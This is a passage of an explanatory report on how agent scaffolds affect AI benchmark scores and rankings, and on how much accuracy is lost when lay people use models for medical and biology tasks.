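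The baseline scaffold was the *ReAct* loop of reasoning, acting and observing. The planner-actor-rater scaffold used one model call to write a plan, another to carry it out with tools, and a third to accept the answer or send it back. The planner-executor scaffold wrote a full plan without tools, then used a fresh call to carry it out.

The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffolds. The last column, calculated from Starace's published results, covers only the two scaffolds with planners, which had identical tools.

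| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Anthropic's three models fit this at Level 1, where the elicitation gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, to 3 for Opus, the strongest. But at Level 2, Opus had the largest gap, scoring 56% with the baseline and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Starace therefore rejected the prediction and concluded that nobody should count on the gap shrinking as models improve.

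The last column suggests the opposite. The baseline gave models a web browser to operate themselves, while the other two scaffolds gave them a search tool and a text editor. Nearly all of Opus's 28-point gap lies between the baseline and the other two scaffolds, so the tools may account for much of it. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, Opus's score differed by 1 point and Haiku's by 26. Starace acknowledges the difference in tools and calls the comparison between these two planning scaffolds the clean one. In that comparison, the prediction holds for Anthropic's models, but Gemini's 11-point gap shows that a strong model can still be sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

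Starace also planned to leave reasoning on, but switched it off for every model to save money. A model that can't reason before it answers may gain more from a scaffold that makes it write out a plan, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

Also, 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, all of them with Anthropic's models, mainly because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's own software library could not read. This error ended 314 attempts, all under the two scaffolds with planners, and the table leaves them out. Counting them as failures cuts the Level 2 gap to 14 points for Opus and 10 for Sonnet. Leaving them out may inflate the planning scaffolds' scores, because the error arose when a model tried to fetch a web page, and questions that need many pages are probably harder than average.

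The best scaffold depended on the model. The planner-executor scaffold gave Gemini the highest Level 2 score in the study, 86%, at the lowest cost per correct answer, but it cut Haiku's Level 1 score from 46% to 23%.

### Gaps on programming benchmarks

Many scaffold comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. In late 2025, Epoch AI reported that switching scaffolds changed scores on this benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Epoch AI considered the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test, especially for weaker models.

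Zhang and colleagues cite larger gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on nine benchmarks. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the project's generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points. SWE-agent is designed for fixing software, while the generalist scaffold has to handle many kinds of task. The gaps therefore show how much a model can lose in a scaffold that doesn't suit the work, but they are weak evidence of how much the choice between two suitable scaffolds matters.

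Connecting a scaffold badly to the benchmark can produce a gap just as large. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. A reader who saw only the lower score might have blamed the scaffold's design or the model.

### Model, scaffold and fit

A high score can come from a strong model, from a good scaffold, or from a scaffold that happens to suit the model. If several models each run under several scaffolds, a tester can separate these by writing each score as

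B(M, H) = μ + α(M) + β(H) + γ(M, H)

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α(M) is model M's average score minus μ, and the scaffold effect β(H) is scaffold H's average score minus μ. The **interaction** γ(M, H) is what remains of the score after subtracting these three terms, and it measures how well scaffold H suits model M.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, provide a striking example. They ran five models under four scaffolds, and also tested Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, with their makers' own models. One of their benchmarks consisted of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs. Two of the models solved this many tasks under two of the scaffolds:

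| Model | OpenHands | Pi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 | 27.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Average | 33.5 | 28.5 | 31 |

Claude solved more tasks than GPT-6 Astra with OpenHands, but fewer with Pi. Averaged over the two scaffolds, Astra solved 3.5 tasks more than the overall mean of 31, and Claude solved 3.5 fewer. Averaged over the two models, runs with OpenHands solved 2.5 tasks more than the mean, and runs with Pi solved 2.5 fewer. If the model and scaffold effects simply added, Claude with OpenHands would solve 31 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 30 tasks. It solved 36, so the interaction is +6. The interaction is also +6 for Astra with Pi, and −6 for the other two combinations.

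Each effect contributes to the variance in proportion to its square. The squares are 12.25 for the model, 6.25 for the scaffold and 36 for the interaction, which add up to 54.5. The model therefore accounts for about 22% of the total, the scaffold for 11% and the interaction for 66%.

The scaffold effect raises or lowers both models equally, so it cannot reverse their ranking. In a two-by-two table, the ranking reverses exactly when the interaction is larger than the model effect, as it is here (the interaction is 6 and the model effect is 3.5).

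Claude's lead of five tasks under OpenHands could be luck, since Li and colleagues scored each combination on a single run. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole change, from 5 tasks ahead to 19 behind under Pi. Based on the logs, a better explanation seems to be that Pi sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs leaves the agent stuck waiting. Across all the models, 34 Pi runs on Terminal-Bench and one other benchmark ended this way. Astra largely avoided the problem by setting its own limits on most of its commands.

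Another safeguard, in OpenHands, stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. It ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs because the model kept sending an edit command with a required part missing. Kimi did best with the openJiuwen scaffold on all three benchmarks in the study, while the best scaffold for each of the other four models varied by benchmark.

A company's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by 8 points on Terminal-Bench. Codex never gave Astra its highest score.

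### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the scaffold often affects an agent's score at least as much as the model does. To test this, they ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice under each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold kept the full history and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one condensed the history, simplified the tool descriptions, retried failures and returned clearer error messages. The full one also checked each step, detected loops and could go back to an earlier state. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

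| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under a given scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the variance across scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance across models. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, points out that this ratio mixes the effects somewhat, because the interaction between scaffold and model contributes to both averages. When the interaction is separated out, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variance and the model for 3%.

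The same arithmetic gives almost the opposite result for Li and colleagues' scores on Terminal-Bench:

| Models and scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: three similar models, three scaffolds from minimal to full | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Li and colleagues: five models, four existing scaffolds | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Li and colleagues: the three strongest models only | 48% | 11% | 41% |

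These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds each study chose. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and designed their scaffolds to range from bare to elaborate, so the scaffold was bound to account for most of the variance. Li and colleagues took four scaffolds that people already use and included models that solve hardly any of the tasks. Among their three strongest models, the scaffold effect is still small, but the interaction between model and scaffold is nearly as large as the model effect. They ran each combination only once, so some of that interaction is chance. *MedicalHarness* repeats every run and reports the variation between repeats as a fourth part of the variance.

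Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength, and say that 7.8 is not a universal figure. Within those limits the claim is plausible. A short task gives the scaffold few chances to lose information or mishandle an error, and a much stronger model will usually win under any sensible scaffold. But the limit on models accounts for much of the result, because selecting models with close scores removes most of the model variance before the experiment starts. Zhang and colleagues also concede that scaffolds affect the leaderboard they used to judge similarity.

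The paper reports six ranking reversals out of a possible nine. Three of the six depend on a half-point difference between two models, which is one success in 200 attempts.

A benchmark can even give nearly the same score with or without a model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer, and the scoring mostly checked the format. Agents built on Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script that used no model scored 96.8. When the researchers left those decisions to the model and compared its records with the correct ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1.

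*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's nine benchmarks. Its statistical model gave about even odds on whether performance varied more between models or between scaffolds. Scaffolds seemed to have more influence than models on which tasks an agent solved, with a probability of 84%. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same average score but succeed on different tasks.

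### Scaffold changes and reruns

Agents' results vary from run to run even when the setup stays the same. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten runs of one setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 6 points. Most scaffold comparisons include only one run of each combination of model and scaffold, so what looks like an effect of the scaffold may be this variation.

Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the scaffold with that of a rerun. They tested seven models under Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%.

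Comparing scaffolds on a single run can easily mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 easier tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-swe-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap on that run alone. When the two runs were combined, no difference was significant.

Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model that Liu and Han ran under all three scaffolds, scored similarly with each. It solved 95.1% of 391 tasks with Claude Code, 93.4% with OpenCode and 93.1% with the much simpler mini-swe-agent. On the hardest 45 tasks, it solved 36 or 37 with Claude Code, 37 with mini-swe-agent and 38 with OpenCode. This agrees with *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where the two stronger models also did about equally well under every scaffold.

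Liu and Han did find scaffold effects for some combinations of model, scaffold and task difficulty. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower on the easier tasks with OpenCode than with the other scaffolds, probably because OpenCode doesn't let a model continue an answer that hits the length limit. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher on the hardest tasks with OpenCode than with mini-swe-agent. Testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong general conclusion about OpenCode.

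The scaffold often affected cost more than score. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task with Claude Code as with OpenCode, without a detectable gain in tasks solved. Li and colleagues found a similar difference for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench. It cost $4.66 per task with Pi and $19.94 with DeepSeek's scaffold, and it scored 8 points lower with the more expensive scaffold.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared scaffolds associated with five model families against a general one from the AI Security Institute's Inspect software, using 570 cases with three attempts at each. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher with its own scaffold than with the general one, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower. The study could not confidently detect a difference for Claude, GPT or Qwen. Even so, Qwen's results differed between the two scaffolds on 134 cases, with 75 solved only with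 one scaffold and 59 only with the other.

These results seem hard to reconcile with Claude's drop from 36 tasks to 19 when Li and colleagues moved it from OpenHands to Pi. One likely reason is that the tasks differ. Terminal-Bench allows up to eight hours per task, which leaves more time for a command to hang or a run to end early. Claude had also failed many of those tasks under every scaffold, whereas Opus 5.5 could already solve most of SWE-bench Verified. The scaffolds differ too, since Liu and Han did not test Pi.

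### METR's attempts to build a better agent

In 2023, when programs such as AutoGPT ran GPT-4 in a loop, many people believed that clever scaffolding could get much more out of a model. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, measured the gain in March 2024 by running versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and general problem solving.

With the same basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded on about 5% of tasks, and the version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools succeeded on about 30%. METR put the gain from that training at 26 points. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These additions raised the score by only 8 more points, to 38%, and the increase was not statistically significant. The versions of AutoGPT and *ReAct* that METR tested did noticeably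 worse than its basic scaffold.

The study suggested that training accounted for most of the improvement, and that a poor scaffold could more easily make an agent worse than a good one could make it much better. METR called the results inconclusive. It had tried a limited set of techniques with restricted access to the model, and more effort might have improved its raw-model baseline. All the models it tested are now obsolete.

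METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) returned to the question with newer models and commercial scaffolds. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR usually measures it with a simple *ReAct* loop or with Triframe, which generates several possible actions and uses other calls to the model to rate them. Sceptics thought products developed specifically for programming should do much better.

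Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, though Triframe's lead was not significant either. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

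The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the products, which assume that a person is there to check the work. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. METR thought small changes to the prompts might help moderately. It also tested GPT-5 instead of the version OpenAI had trained for Codex, but doubted that the Codex version would even double the time horizon.

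### When does a ranking survive a new scaffold?

Hardy and colleagues measured how far different scaffolds agree about the order of models. With enough tasks, their measure approaches

agreement = V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction))

where V stands for variance. The scaffold effect is missing from the formula because it moves all the models together. An agreement of 1 means that any two scaffolds would rank the models the same way, and an agreement near 0 means that one ranking says almost nothing about the other.

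Agreement varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests how well agents use websites. The estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds to compare, but the plausible ranges for these two benchmarks do not overlap (0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard and almost 0 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web).

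Adding more tasks would hardly improve how reliably a benchmark ranks the models themselves, separately from their scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimated that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise this reliability from 0.148 to 0.153 for Online-Mind2Web, and by no more than about 0.10 for any benchmark. Extra tasks show more precisely how each model does with the scaffolds already tested, but they provide no information about other scaffolds.

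The same benchmarks ranked complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, with high reliability (0.94 to 0.99). A company choosing between two finished products can therefore trust the benchmarks' ranking of them more than a researcher can trust the same ranking to compare the underlying models.

Agreement also depends on which models are compared. Putting the raw variances from Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench scores into the formula gives about 0.90 for all five models and 0.54 for the strongest three. GPT-6 Astra will outscore DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solved at most 6 of the 63 tasks, with almost any scaffold. Deciding between Astra and Claude is harder, and people usually consult leaderboards for comparisons like that.

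### Does the gap shrink?

The best evidence that the effect shrinks as models improve comes from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten models under seven scaffolds on 274 everyday work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or sorting application documents. Models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, scored between 66.5 and 73.1, while Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two weakest, scored between 25.9 and 65.1. In the Goose scaffold, which has no tool for reading text files, Qwen3.8-27B kept trying to call one. Other models in Goose read the files through the command line.

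The gap between scaffolds did not shrink as clearly when only fully correct work counted. The earlier scores give partial credit, so a report with one missing section still earns most of the marks. Sol earned full credit on 23% of tasks with Claude Code and 32% with a scaffold called Hermes. For GLM-5.3, also a strong model, the rate varied by 13.5 points across the scaffolds. Each combination ran only once, so chance explains some of this, but the scaffold may still matter for a strong model when the whole job has to be done.

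A small gap between scaffolds can also mean that the test is too easy to show a larger one. In Li and colleagues' study, no combination of model and scaffold scored much above 60% on Terminal-Bench. Across the four scaffolds used with every model, Claude Opus 5's score on that benchmark varied by 27 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 11. DeepSeek V4 Pro's varied by only 6, because it failed nearly every task whichever scaffold it used. The gap can be largest when a model can do many of the tasks but not reliably. As models get stronger, they move out of that range on old benchmarks and into it on new ones.

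The training in planning and error recovery that Guo and colleagues describe could reduce how much a scaffold adds. But training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on examples from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the scores of models without that training varied far less.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that better models will make scaffolds unimportant, noting that scaffolds have grown more complex as models have improved. But added complexity is weak evidence of better performance. Liu and Han cite a test of 35 successive releases of one scaffold with the same model. Token use nearly doubled over those releases, but the score did not improve significantly.

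Better models can take over some of the scaffold's work but not all of it. Pi had no time limit, so GPT-6 Astra set its own. But it could not compensate on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold discarded its earlier reasoning, because a model cannot recover text it never receives.

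## What is lost when ordinary people use a capable model?

Users, like scaffolds, can keep a model from receiving information it needs. Someone asking about a headache may not mention a stiff neck because they don't know that it matters. Even if the model names the right illness, they may overlook it and decide they have a different one. Neither mistake affects **standalone performance**, the score a model gets when testers give it the full task with no user in between.

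The two losses together can be very large. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that three models working alone named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without a model did better than those who used one.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

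Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, each with symptoms, details of the patient's life and a medical history. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each patient's symptoms.

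In the autumn of 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and listed the conditions they considered. A list counted as correct if it included at least one condition that the doctors named.

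Using a model made people worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group, who used their usual methods, had 1.76 times the odds of success, which works out at a success rate of no more than about 48%.

The models made less difference to what people decided to do. On their own, the models chose the best course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The loss is smaller here mainly because the models themselves were not very good at choosing what to do. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant.

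### From GPT-4o's answer to the user's

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions that came up in them. This makes it possible to see roughly where the correct answers disappeared. For GPT-4o, the figures are:

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o receives the full scenario | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o names one at some point in a conversation | 65.7% |
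| The participant puts one in the final answer | under 34.5% |

About 29 percentage points are lost before the model names a relevant condition, and at least 31 more are lost afterwards. The split is approximate because a participant could also list a relevant condition that the model never mentioned.

To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine did not. Some people mostly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steer a model toward one explanation. One participant held back details to test the model's suggestions against them.

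The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model's first answer was right, but it added wrong suggestions after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave a user in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Thirty conversations are too few to determine how much of the first loss came from the users and how much from the models.

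The second loss happened after the model had named a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. Someone who picked at random from the model's suggestions would be right about 34% of the time, so participants' judgement added very little.

Choosing at random among the model's suggestions would also produce a loss of about the observed size. If a model names two conditions and one is right, a person who keeps one at random drops the right one half the time, and 34.5% is roughly half of 65.7%. Part of the second loss therefore comes from scoring, because a longer list has more chances to contain something relevant. But a patient has to act on one explanation, and the models evidently didn't make clear which of their suggestions fitted best.

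Lay readers may also have trouble telling a good medical answer from a mediocre one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. The groups were tiny, but the result fits the larger trial.

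### Exams and simulated patients

A developer would like to detect such failures without recruiting a thousand people. Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests, and neither worked.

The first was a set of 236 medical licensing questions, chosen from the MedQA benchmark to match the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed. For every combination of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam while fewer than 20% of its users named a relevant condition. The exam scores also barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

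In the second test, another model played the patient. It received the scenario, consulted the assistant and answered the same two questions as the human participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, so some information was lost between the two models, but far less than with people. Again, simulated users' scores did not predict which scenarios real users would find difficult. If the two sets of scores had risen in step, a line fitted through them would have had a slope of 1. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, and a weak relationship is still possible.

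The simulated users also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real users of the same model in the same scenario disagreed much more, presumably because they left out different details and interpreted the answers differently.

### Old models, actors and complete cases

All three models in the trial are now obsolete. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them would do better too. The models in the trial could already name a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure by only about five percentage points. Any large improvement for users would have to come from better questions or clearer answers.

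OpenAI's later models did not steadily get better at choosing a course of action, although there was more room to improve there. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 OpenAI models, without users, on 45 cases. The small reasoning model o1-mini did best, with 74% correct. GPT-5 was the only model that missed any emergencies. It missed two or three out of 20, depending on whether it reasoned first.

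*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer health questions, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. The product recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but advised some patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to get checked within one or two days. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect typical use, because the product is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context. That may be true, but then its safety depends on the kind of exchange in which Bean's participants lost much of the model's accuracy.

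Another objection is that the participants weren't ill. A person with a real headache knows how it feels, can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and has more at stake than the £2.25 these participants earned. But pain and fear could make a real patient worse at describing symptoms or reading a long answer, and it's hard to say which effect is larger. The control group was acting too, though, so the artificial situation alone does not easily explain why the people with models did worse.

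The most serious problem with the comparison is that, when tested alone, the models received a complete case that doctors had already organised. Bean's participants had the same text in front of them and could have passed it on, but a real patient has no such text, and doctors get the information by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the interview were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. It therefore seems unfair to blame patients for everything they fail to mention, and a model that gives medical advice should be able to interview them.

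### How well do newer models ask questions?

In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) measured how models perform when they have to collect the facts themselves. They used 1,000 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one version, a model received the full case, including scans and test results. In the other, it started with a single sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It could then ask a simulated patient up to 50 questions or request tests, and it received a result only if the original doctors had run that test.

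The researchers also asked every model to make a diagnosis from the interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer. For the four strongest models, the table shows the percentage of diagnoses that were at least partly correct.

| Model | Full case | Own interview | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
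| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |

GPT-6 Luna was the best at diagnosing from a full case but only third best when it had to conduct the interview. When it used GLM's questions, it did slightly better than GLM itself, so its main weakness was in gathering information. Asking for more information wasn't enough, since interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were usually a little longer than successful ones. The useful questions were those that helped distinguish one possible illness from another.

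A drop of 36 points probably exaggerates what would happen with an ordinary complaint. The journal publishes difficult and unusual cases, and the full version may include a test result that nearly reveals the diagnosis. The simulated patient also volunteered nothing. The models were mostly small and cheap, and their makers' flagship models might interview better. Still, people can do better under similar restrictions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and models questioned the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases, with at most 20 turns. The physicians diagnosed 48% correctly, nearly twice as many as the models.

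Models often give advice before asking questions. Hua and colleagues tested recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted patients whose first messages were vague, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". In 9 of 12 runs, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. For the sore leg, all three models suggested treatments for a strained muscle before asking about signs of a blood clot. They were more careful with a patient who wrote "chest hurt", so the problem was worst when a dangerous condition sounded harmless.

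A short general instruction to establish the facts before advising reduced the 9 runs to none. Even with the instruction, the models didn't always ask the right questions. One patient was vomiting and had skipped an insulin injection, but only one of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication. The patients followed a script and each run took place once, so this is more a demonstration than a measurement.

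More elaborate interviewing systems can recover some of the loss. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), several agents work together and choose questions that distinguish between competing diagnoses. With simulated patients, this system closed 52.3% of the gap between a basic interviewer and a model with full information.

### A trial with real symptoms

Simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford trial, so results from real users deserve more weight. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited users of Google's Fitbit app who had symptoms of their own, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation with one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user guide the conversation, much as an ordinary chat product does. Two worked through the standard questions doctors ask, such as when the symptoms started and what makes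 them worse. The other two chose their own questions.

A panel of doctors checked 517 of the conversations against diagnoses that participants said they had received from a health professional. An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the right one. Even with an old model, the four versions instructed to interview the user were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that left the user in charge. The chatbot listed the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases when it asked standard questions and in 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance.

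This partly answers the objection about acting, since people with real symptoms also left out things that mattered until the chatbot asked. But Breda and colleagues measured what the chatbot concluded, not what its users did, so the trial doesn't measure the second loss, in which a person receives a correct suggestion and doesn't adopt it. It also has no full-information score, so we can't tell how much of the first loss the questions removed. The trial used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is no longer a current model.

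People seem happy to answer a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering. But being asked questions may also make users less careful. In an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whom an assistant first asked for clarification felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also spent less time reviewing its recommendations and more often accepted faulty ones unchanged. Users of a system that asks questions first could therefore get more correct answers from it but also accept more of its errors.

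### When a person lowers the score

It may seem odd that a person with a good model can do worse than the model alone, since the person could always copy its answer. Suppose the model is right with probability m. The user keeps a right answer with probability a, and replaces a wrong answer with a right one with probability r. Together they are right with probability

ma + (1 − m)r

If a model is right 95% of the time, a user who keeps nine out of ten of its right answers loses 9.5 percentage points, and correcting every mistake would gain back only 5. If the model is right 20% of the time, the same user loses 2 points and gains 8 by correcting just one mistake in ten. As models improve, users must therefore get better at recognising right answers, or their changes will lower the score. The formula assumes that the model gets the same information in both cases, so it covers only the second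 of the two losses.

This can happen to experts too. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, but the doctors could understand the answers, so medical knowledge alone does not seem to be enough to use a model well.

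Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a similar comparison with 57 people who had little biology experience. The participants worked on difficult questions and computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others also had several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with the models as well. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, even though the novices could compare several models and search the web.

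| Benchmark | Novices with models | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% |

The third row is an average of several models, so the best one probably beat the novices there too. The clear exception is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The models did worst on this benchmark, so, as the formula suggests, people had the most wrong answers to correct and the fewest right ones to spoil. This result is less certain because a few participants found some of the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on the benchmark early.

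These novices gained much more from models than Bean's participants, who gained nothing, because they had hours instead of minutes and a choice of models. They also had less to convey, since they could pass on the exam questions as written, so most of the remaining loss was the second kind. In line with this, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring is sensible on a test where the models usually do better than the user, but it would be poor advice where they don't.

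Written tests leave out practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, too few to rule out a real benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

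A chatbot can't do laboratory work, so there is no score for the model alone to compare with these figures. They can instead be compared with the predictions of specialists and experienced forecasters, who expected 27% of the group with models to finish the core tasks, and 12% of the group without. The participants with models did get further through the individual steps, but the models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the one task where enough people succeeded to allow a comparison, participants who used the models more heavily did no better than those who used them less.

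## What do expert users do differently, and can it be taught?

Some people get much more out of the same models than the novices in these trials did. They may know more about the subject, have more skill with the model, or both. Knowledge of the subject seems to make the bigger difference, though ordinary competence is enough to get much of the benefit. People also get better at using models through trial and error. The benefit of formal training is less clear, and some experienced professionals have worked more slowly with a model than without one.

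### Seven times as much reasoning

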